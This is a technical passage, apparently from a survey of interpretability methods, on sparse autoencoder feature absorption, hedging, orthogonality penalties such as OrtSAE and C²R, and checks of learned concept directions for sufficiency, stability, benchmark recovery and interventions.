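The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so reconstruction error doesn't discourage absorption. But the scores add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on their sum is lowest when absorption is complete. Fixing the length of the decoder directions at 1 weakens this incentive without removing it, because the specific feature then needs a score of 1.41 to replace two scores of 1. SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising scores also favour absorption, since it frees a place for another feature.

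Absorption can also be partial. When the amount of the general concept varied, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but with a score of only about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature's score was 0.67 in cases with both concepts. Absorption therefore does not require a strict hierarchy, and a threshold that counts a feature only as on or off would miss some of it.

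The same thing happens in real language models. In the third layer of Gemma 2-2B, an SAE had a feature that fired on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short". A second feature fired on "short" and its variants. The second feature's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the first feature fired on other words, so it added a similar amount of the concept. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the second feature's decoder direction, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

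They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They distinguish it from feature splitting, in which a general feature divides into recognisable parts. For example, one SAE had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Splitting does less harm because someone can find both features and combine them, whereas absorption gives a feature exceptions that its top examples don't reveal.

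Their measure of absorption is conservative. It counts a case only if the main features for a letter don't fire at all, a linear classifier still recognises the letter, and one other feature clearly accounts for the model's answer. It therefore misses partial absorption and cases in which several features together account for the answer.

### Hedging

The toy SAE had one feature for every concept, but a language model's dictionary probably has far fewer features than the model has concepts, which creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this problem in *Feature Hedging* by training an SAE with a single feature on data with two orthogonal concepts.

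If the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched the more common one. If the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature mixed in some of the second, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. If the second concept was less likely when the first was present, the feature included a negative amount of the second. This mixing is called feature hedging.

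Minimising reconstruction error can make a feature mix two concepts that occur together. Suppose the first concept occurs alone in 30 per cent of activations and with the second in 10 per cent. A feature that matches the first concept exactly doesn't reconstruct the second, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. For a feature of length one that uses the same vector for reading and writing, the error is lowest when the vector is tilted 17 degrees towards the second concept. The error then falls to 0.07 because the feature reconstructs part of the second concept, although it no longer reconstructs the first exactly.

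A stronger sparsity penalty helps when the second concept is merely more common alongside the first. In that case, a feature for the first concept that includes some of the second also fires when the second occurs alone, and a strong enough penalty can prevent this. The penalty doesn't help in a strict hierarchy, where the second concept never occurs alone, because adding a positive or negative component of it doesn't make the feature fire more often.

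To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the new features. If an old feature had been hedging, its decoder direction should shift once a new feature takes over the concept that the old one had mixed in. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In Gemma 2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536.

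Larger dictionaries have less hedging but more absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, faces the same trade-off. The small inner dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, which prevents absorption but encourages hedging.

A separation penalty can do little about hedging, because it pushes features away from each other and the concept mixed into a hedging feature has no feature of its own. A CAV can overlap with an unlabelled concept for the same reason. The penalty is more likely to help with absorption, where both concepts have features and the specific concept's feature visibly contains the general concept.

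### OrtSAE

An early forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested adding the absolute cosines between all pairs of decoder directions to the SAE's loss. The penalty was meant to address a related failure called feature composition. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by learning their combination, such as "red square", in addition to "red" and "square" or in place of a rarer concept. The post also proposed using the penalty to test whether concepts are far from orthogonal, in which case it should make reconstruction much worse. A commenter tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 features, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. But comparing every pair at every training step would take too much computation for a large dictionary.

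Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, solved this by comparing features within random groups. At each training step, they divide the dictionary into K groups C₁, …, C_K of equal size. For each feature, they find the closest other feature in its group and square the cosine:

L_orth = (1/K) Σₖ (1/|Cₖ|) Σ_{i in Cₖ} ( max_{j in Cₖ, j≠i} cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )²,

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. They add this to the ordinary SAE loss with a weight of 0.25.

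Each group has 8,192 features, so a dictionary of 65,536 has eight groups. This cuts the number of cosines from 4.3 billion to 0.54 billion. A dictionary twice as large has twice as many groups of the same size, so the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its square. But two near-copies are usually in different groups. With eight groups, they share one in about one step out of eight. Training on 500 million tokens (words or word pieces) in batches of 2,048 takes about 244,000 steps, so a pair still shares a group about 30,000 times.

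Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well. Training then took 11 per cent longer than for an ordinary SAE. Using 64 smaller groups cut the extra time to 4 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour rose to 0.20, compared with 0.10 for four groups.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 features. The main baseline was BatchTopK, an SAE that keeps only the highest scores in each batch, which fixes the average number of active features in advance. OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with the added penalty. In its abstract, *OrtSAE* (ICLR 2026) reports 9 per cent more distinct features, 65 per cent less absorption, 15 per cent less composition and 6 per cent better removal of spurious correlations. These figures are for an average of 70 active features.

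Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with BatchTopK, calling a feature unique if its cosine with every feature of the other SAE was below 0.2. By this rule, 9 per cent of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5 per cent of BatchTopK's. OrtSAE therefore found directions that BatchTopK lacked, but its dictionary didn't necessarily contain 9 per cent more concepts. SAEs trained from different random seeds also differ, so comparing two ordinary SAEs with different seeds would have been a useful baseline.

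The composition measure also favours OrtSAE. A second SAE, with a quarter as many features, learns to reconstruct the first one's decoder directions, and a good reconstruction counts as a sign that the directions share parts. But nearly orthogonal directions are hard to rebuild from a smaller set whatever they mean, so even a dictionary of random vectors would do very well on this test.

The results for absorption and spurious correlations are stronger evidence because the penalty doesn't target them directly. The absorption test uses first letters, as Chanin and colleagues did, and also other hierarchies. The spurious-correlation test checks whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from using gender, for example, to predict a profession. The table gives results from layer 20 of two models, again with 70 active features. Higher is better in the first and last columns of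 numbers, and lower is better in the others.

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Average highest cosine | Composition | Absorption | Removal of spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
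| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half in both models and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. The Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than OrtSAE and removed spurious correlations better, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The three performed about equally on other tests, such as how well a language model could describe a feature from its examples.

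Imposing orthogonality hardly worsened reconstruction in the forum post's test, so it looks like a reasonable assumption by that measure. But the test is easy for large dictionaries to pass. For 65,536 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the average cosine between a vector and its nearest neighbour is about 0.09, so a great many different dictionaries are nearly orthogonal. If one of them reconstructs the activations well, that doesn't show that it contains the model's own concepts.

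The BatchTopK SAE had a feature that fired only on the word "Queen". Its decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE features, one for the word itself and one for titles and royalty in general. This is a good outcome because OrtSAE stores the general concept once and the specific feature adds what is left. The arrangement resembles the conditional orthogonality that MP-SAE assumes.

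A penalty on cosines can miss an absorbing pair such as the "short" feature and the main "starts with S" feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", and the main feature had about 0.6. If their decoder directions had nothing else in common, the cosine between them would be about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07. Even among 8,192 random vectors in that space, a vector's cosine with its nearest neighbour is typically 0.08, so a penalty on the closest neighbour would usually act on some other pair. Many absorbing pairs presumably overlap more than these two, or OrtSAE would not have reduced absorption as much as it did.

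### C²R

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because it changes the decoder directions, while absorption depends on which features fire on which inputs. It also applies the same pressure to every feature, which could push a rare or newly started feature away from a good direction before it settles. They argue that the underlying problem is that sparsity penalties treat each activation separately, and so do not reward an SAE for representing a concept with the same feature every time.

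Their alternative, cross-sample consistency regularisation, looks at a feature's scores across a whole batch. Let zᵢ be the list of feature i's scores on all activations in the batch, and ‖zᵢ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Let j be the feature whose decoder direction is closest to that of i, and let ρᵢ be their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The loss for m features is

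L_C²R = (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖).

The squared cosine switches the loss off for features at right angles to each other, so that unrelated features don't merge. Like OrtSAE, the method searches for the closest neighbour within random groups of 8,192 features and computes the loss every fifth step.

A case with two concepts shows what the part in brackets does by itself. Suppose a general concept sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with a specific one. Let S be the sum of its squared amounts over the activations where it occurs alone, and C the same sum where both are present. Let R be the sum of squares of the residual, which is what the specific concept adds. Let a be the share of the general concept that the specific feature takes over when both are present, so that a = 0 means no overlap and a = 1 means full absorption. (The paper's own symbol for this, α, has conflicting definitions.)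 The ungated loss is then

√(S + (1 − a)²C) + √(R + a²C).

Each square root is the longest side of a right-angled triangle. The first triangle has sides √S and (1 − a)√C, and the second has sides √R and a√C. Placed end to end, the two longest sides form a path that covers √S + √R horizontally and √C vertically, whatever the value of a. The path is shortest when it is straight, so both parts must have the same slope:

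(1 − a)/√S = a/√R, which gives a = 1/(1 + √(S/R)).

The ungated loss is therefore never lowest at zero overlap unless the residual is zero. Jin and colleagues measured S/R for pairs with absorption in layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B and found a median of 81.56. At that ratio the loss is lowest at an overlap of 0.10. They also checked whether each pair's overlap was above its own minimum, where the loss pushes it down, and this was true for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs. In the others the overlap was already small, and the loss would increase it slightly. (The formula in the paper's main text has the 1 under the square root, but the one in its appendix agrees with the derivation here.)

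Chanin and colleagues' four-concept example has a much lower ratio. In a batch of 100 activations, the general concept occurs alone in 20 and with the specific one in 5. So S is 20, C and R are both 5, and the ungated loss is lowest at an overlap of one third. The table compares the penalties at that overlap and at both extremes.

| Overlap a | Sum of scores (ordinary sparsity penalty) | Ungated loss | Squared cosine | Gated loss |
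|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.82 |

The ordinary sparsity penalty favours full absorption. The ungated loss discourages full absorption but is lowest when some overlap remains. Only the gated loss is lowest at zero overlap, because it includes the squared cosine, which depends only on the decoder directions. Without the part in brackets, the formula is essentially OrtSAE's penalty. C²R is therefore roughly OrtSAE's penalty weighted by how active the features are, so the two methods differ less than the objection suggests.

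The weighting could still matter. If one feature fires a hundred times less often than another, with similar scores, its list has one tenth the Euclidean length, so it is pushed less strongly. This fits the finding that dead features are rarer with C²R than with OrtSAE. The weighting also makes the method's settings depend on the training set-up, since doubling the batch size or the activations increases the lists' lengths. In batches of 2,048, the recommended weight of 5 was the largest that didn't harm reconstruction, which began to worsen at 10.

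The next table compares the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B. The first two columns of numbers are averages over five training runs with about 100 active features, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| SAE | Average highest cosine | Absorption | Removal of spurious correlations | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.117 | 0.10% |
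| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.086 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.90% |

C²R had slightly less absorption than OrtSAE, but the intervals overlap, so this comparison doesn't show which is better. C²R also had less absorption in the other tests: in a deeper layer of Gemma, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with twice as much training text, and with more varied text. The gap was largest in Llama-3-8B, where absorption was 0.041 for C²R and 0.098 for OrtSAE. C²R therefore probably improves on OrtSAE, by an amount that depends on the model. Adding C²R's loss to OrtSAE reduced absorption from 0.061 to 0.052 in one comparison.

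The paper doesn't establish why C²R does better. Jin and colleagues found that removing the gate badly damaged reconstruction, and that comparing all pairs instead of nearest neighbours damaged it less. Neither test separates the loss's effect on the scores from its effect on the decoder directions. Keeping the gate but blocking gradients through the cosine could separate them. If absorption still fell, that would directly support the consistency argument.

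The Matryoshka SAE is still the better choice for minimizing absorption in most of these tests, but it introduces hedging and reconstructs slightly less accurately. C²R or OrtSAE is a better choice when accurate reconstruction matters most. Both C²R and OrtSAE miss pairs like "short" and "starts with S", because a pair with a cosine of 0.07 has a gate of only 0.005.

### Retraining a model to fit its dictionary

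Less absorption makes features more reliable as detectors. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use a theorem and an experiment to address the separate question of whether nearly orthogonal features also give better control.

The theorem assumes that an activation is a sum of d decoder directions of length one, and that the rest of the network reads each concept with that same direction. Adding an amount δ of concept j then changes the reading of concept k by δ times the cosine between their directions. Squaring these unwanted changes and adding them up gives δ² Σ cos². Averaged over all concepts, this is δ²(d − 1)μ, where μ is the average squared cosine. The paper turns this into a limit on the error in the model's output probabilities after the intervention:

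average squared error ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(d − 1)μ.

Z holds the true amounts of the concepts, G is the matrix of cosines, and ‖A‖ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the readings. The first term is the error that overlap causes even without an intervention, and the second is the spillover from the intervention.

The limit supports the idea that less overlap allows less spill-over, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that (d − 1)μ is at least 27.4, and random directions already give 28.4. Even the best possible dictionary would let the squared spill-over add up to 27 times the square of the intended change. Real SAEs avoid most of this because their encoders set small scores to zero, a step the theorem leaves out. The theorem also excludes separate reading directions, which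 can prevent spill-over in smaller sets.

Miller and colleagues took an existing SAE with 65,536 features, 20 of them active at a time, and placed it after layer 13 of Gemma 2-2B's 26 layers, so that everything the later layers receive passes through the SAE. They first trained the SAE on mathematical word problems with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions, summed over pairs. To save time, they computed the penalty on 1,024 random features per step. They then froze the decoder and trained the SAE's encoder and the language model's attention layers to work with the frozen decoder. They did this with penalty weights of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, was about the same for all four.

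The main test used 12 features that stood for male first names and 30 problems about a man. While the model solved a problem about Mike, for example, the researchers switched off the "Mike" feature and inserted the feature for another name. Replacing each name with each of the other 11 in every problem gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The original name almost always disappeared, and accuracy hardly differed. In another example, the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the right answer.

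Successful insertion can still have side effects, so the researchers also measured how much else changed. Text overlap is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order in the new answer. Feature change measures how much the set of SAE features the model used differs with and without the swap.

| Penalty weight | Text overlap | Feature change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
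| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than none on both measures, though the confidence intervals for text overlap touch. Both intermediate penalties did worse than none. Overlap between the directions fell steadily as the penalty grew, so both measures should have improved steadily too if that overlap alone determined the spill-over. Tests with other words also gave mixed results. The strongest penalty clearly improved text overlap but not feature change for animals, and feature change but not text overlap for locations.

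The insertion result is more consistent. The success rate for names rose with each increase in the penalty, and again in Llama 3.2 1B. But there appears to have been only one training run per model at each penalty weight, and the confidence intervals reflect the choice of test examples, not variation between runs. With the strongest penalty, the model also used only about two thirds as many features as it did without one. A dictionary with fewer active features may have fewer near-copies of "Mike" to compete with the inserted name, which could explain part of the gain.

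The most important limit is that Miller and colleagues retrained the language model to fit the directions, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma's concepts were nearly orthogonal to begin with. It does show that a model can work with a nearly orthogonal dictionary, and that swapping features can then become easier. The method can help make a model easier to control if retraining is an option, but it can't explain an existing model, because retraining changes the representations to be explained.

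## Checking a finished set of directions

Five checks apply to any finished set of directions, whether it has 40 labelled concepts or 65,536 unlabelled features. They test whether the directions preserve the network's predictions, whether they differ from one another, whether they reappear after retraining, whether the method recovers concepts known in advance, and whether changing one concept leaves the others alone. A set can pass one check and fail the rest. Any examples used in the checks should be held out from training.

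### Sufficiency

A set is sufficient if its concept scores contain the information the network uses to make predictions. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues measures this, but it depends on how well an extra network trains. Kůr and colleagues relate completeness to two errors that are easier to measure.

Their setting has an encoder that turns activations into concept scores, a decoder that rebuilds activations from the scores, and a "head", which is the rest of the network after the chosen layer. The reconstruction error is the root-mean-square distance between the activations and their rebuilt versions. The prediction error is the root-mean-square difference between the network's original output and the head's output on the rebuilt activations. Incompleteness is the smallest error that any function of the concept scores could make in reproducing the original output. Then

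incompleteness ≤ prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify the distance between two activations. The left inequality holds because rebuilding the activation and applying the head is itself a function of the concept scores, so the best function can't do worse. The right one follows from the definition of L.

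Suppose the head computes a class score of 3z₁ + 4z₂ from an activation (z₁, z₂). For a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector, √(9 + 16) = 5. With the single concept direction (1, 0), the activations (2, 0.3) and (2, 0.1) both get a concept score of 2, and the decoder rebuilds both as (2, 0). The reconstruction error is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2) = 0.22, so the prediction error can be at most 1.12. The original class scores are 7.2 and 6.4, but the rebuilt activations both give 6, so the prediction error is 0.89. Any function of the concept score must give the same prediction for both inputs. The best single value is 6.8, which is off by 0.4 for each, so the incompleteness is 0.4.

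The bound that the reconstruction error places on the prediction error is loose in practice. Kůr and colleagues extracted 5 to 50 concepts from ResNet-50 with five methods, including PCA, k-means and an SAE. The prediction error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth one step earlier, where the activations still have 49 positions. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the head's output, and errors at different positions partly cancelled.

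The prediction error was a good guide to incompleteness. When the researchers trained other functions of the concept scores to reduce the error, it fell by at most about 9 per cent. An analyst can therefore often skip the extra training and run the head on the rebuilt activations. Both tests used a linear head, so this may not hold for a layer far from the output.

A prediction error is bad if it is not much lower than the error from replacing every activation with the average activation. Computing the error separately for each class is useful because a rare class can lose its concepts with little effect on the overall average error.

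A perfect result doesn't show that anyone can understand the directions. In a layer with 512 dimensions, 512 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so their scores determine every activation exactly. All three quantities in the inequality are then zero, although none of the vectors stands for a concept. Kůr and colleagues note that their guarantees don't establish whether people can interpret the concepts.

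### Distinctness

The most useful measure for finding duplicates is each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other direction, along with a list of the closest pairs and their top examples. The average cosine similarity can be low even when some directions are duplicates.

Random vectors show how much overlap to expect by chance. Among 70 random directions in 512 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.10 with its nearest neighbor, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.15. Real patches overlap more than random vectors do, so cosines between randomly chosen patches are a fairer comparison for directions trained to lie close to real patches.

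Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 and the same top examples are almost certainly duplicates. Moderate overlap is harder to interpret, since it can mean either that the concepts are related or that a direction blends more than one concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example of blending. They trained SAEs on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and compared the directions for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between these directions was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. They attribute the difference to the general concept "starts with a", which had its own direction in the larger SAE but was partly mixed into each prefix direction in the smaller one.

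Since even orthogonal directions can give every patch the same score, the analyst should also check the correlation between their scores on new examples.

### Stability across training runs

If a set of directions reflects the network rather than randomness in training, retraining from a different random start should produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this for SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, much as Fel and colleagues did to measure stability. A feature counted as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both.

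Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it.

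Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict quite reliably where the feature was active. Its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A feature that appears in just one run may therefore represent a real concept that the other runs did not learn.

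Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across training runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

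As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same subspace from run to run, so they weren't simply noise. This suggests that different SAEs often divide the same region along different axes. As a remedy, the researchers pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

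A stability figure is hard to interpret without the training settings, because the number of features active at a time can change it greatly. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three random seeds. With 64 features active at a time, 64 per cent of features had a match in both other runs. With 256 active, only 3.4 per cent did. Many features in the SAEs with 256 active were almost never used, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

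Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run, which would make the other runs unnecessary. The best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82, was a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. To their surprise, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Matched features were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they were not accidental matches with some nearby direction. An analyst who deletes features only because they have close neighbours may therefore remove some of the most reproducible ones.

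Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about what SAEs find. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features, called atoms, from a large fixed dictionary. They proved that an SAE too small for the whole dictionary still recovers the most common atoms if it is given the right number of active features. The proof covers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit. If the constant were 2 and the left-out atoms had a combined frequency of 5 per cent, it would cover all atoms present in at least 10 per cent of inputs. Larger SAEs should then keep the same atoms and add rarer ones.

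The tests used two embedding models and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, whereas PCA directions mostly had no matches, and the share that matched never exceeded 15 per cent.

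The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return in large enough dictionaries, as the feature for "starts with a" did. Small SAEs had a direction for it, medium-sized ones had only blends such as "a" plus "ab", and the largest had separate directions for the general and specific prefixes. Medium-sized SAEs no longer lost the general feature when the researchers allowed more active features, so overly strict sparsity probably caused the loss.

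These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than the percentages suggest. Peng and colleagues compared a small dictionary with larger ones, which gave each feature more possible matches. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size and included rare features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000. The share of stable features can therefore fall while their number grows, but these figures can't prove that this happens because they come from different models and matching rules.

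The evidence for atoms is still limited. The proof's guarantee covers a smaller share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows, and the experiments used embedding models rather than the inner layers of models that generate text. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, also predicted that different embedding models would share features. In the later version's largest SAEs, about 11,000 of 131,072 features (8 per cent) matched across the two models.

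Stability can't show that a direction represents a single concept. If two concepts always occur together, SAEs of different sizes and seeds may all learn the same blend of the two.

### Tests with known answers

Artificial data let researchers compare learned directions with the true ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction and its own frequency, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

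To make features occur together, the benchmark draws a normally distributed number for each feature and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be active 5 per cent of the time has a threshold of 1.64. Features with correlated numbers tend to be active together. There are 134 million pairs of features, too many to set each correlation by hand, so the numbers partly depend on 25 shared random factors, and features that depend on the same factors become correlated.

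The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A specific feature can be active only when the general feature above it is, and its strength then rises and falls with the general feature's. At most one feature in each group of siblings can be active at a time. These rules make specific features rarer, so the benchmark raises their initial probabilities. For example, a feature meant to occur in 2 per cent of activations, under one that occurs in 10 per cent, starts with a probability of 20 per cent, plus a correction for the limit on siblings.

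Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few. They measured how well each SAE feature detected its closest true feature with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector has few false alarms and few misses. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

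Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had recovered the true features. The matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. Stronger correlations between features also generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the F1 score.

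In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common, as the theory of atomic features would predict.

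A bad score on such a benchmark is more informative than a good one. The data are built from linear directions, so a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real network. But the true directions in *SynthSAEBench* are also nearly orthogonal, which favours methods with a separation penalty. The benchmark therefore can't test how the penalty affects concepts whose directions overlap.

For a real network, a set of directions can be compared with directions fitted using labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the names first appear. For each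 value of an attribute, they computed a vector by averaging the activations over sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. Adding a sentence's three matching vectors to the overall average approximates its activation.

They tested this supervised dictionary and several SAEs in three ways:

- **Sufficiency:** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.
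- **Necessity:** They kept only the average activation and the part that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary captures what the task needs, the preference should largely disappear.
- **Editing:** They subtracted the vector for one name, added the vector for another, and checked whether the model chose the same next word as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that really had the new name.

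In the editing test, each edit could change only two SAE features. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. Otherwise, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing everything at once, without separating the attributes.

Standard SAEs trained on these sentences did well on sufficiency and necessity but gave poor control, so a set of directions can preserve a task's information without giving useful control over it. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, edited attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests.

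This benchmark takes a lot of work because someone has to find out which attributes the network uses. It also suits tasks with a fixed template. Simple averages work well here because the template allows any two names in either order. A joint fit would be a better benchmark for correlated attributes.

### Interventions and random controls

To test control, an analyst changes one concept and measures all the others. The name-swap test in Gemma showed that a success rate alone is not enough.

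RAVEL, a test of factual knowledge in language models, measures how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves others. To move Paris to Japan, for example, training selects which SAE features to copy from the activation for "Tokyo" into the one for "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The final score is the average of the two measures.

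Comparing a method with random directions shows how much of such a score comes from learning. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second could train its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed, random encoder. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active. "Detection" is the accuracy of the single best feature at recognising a labelled concept, where guessing gives 0.5.

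| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and that the usual tests can't establish that features are meaningful. This is convincing for detection, because among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept. A detection score of 0.72 therefore means little when random directions reach 0.69.

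Their conclusion is less convincing for editing. It relies on the best restricted version for each measure, which for RAVEL is the one whose decoder is kept near its random start. The directions in that decoder are not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, while the closest of 73,728 random vectors would typically reach only 0.09. The result shows that roughly correct directions are good enough for this test, but it does not show that random ones are.

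The truly random decoder scored 0.55, only slightly better than making no change. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but fails to change the intended one. In layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish good directions from bad ones there. Reporting the two halves of the score separately would make such failures obvious. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE with a random, fixed decoder did significantly worse at editing names. Intervention therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones better than detection does.

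The same control works for a single direction. The analyst adds 19 random vectors of the same length to the same activations, one at a time, and measures each one's effect on the intended concept. If the learned direction is no better than random, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. Side effects should be compared at equal strength, as with the necktie edits.

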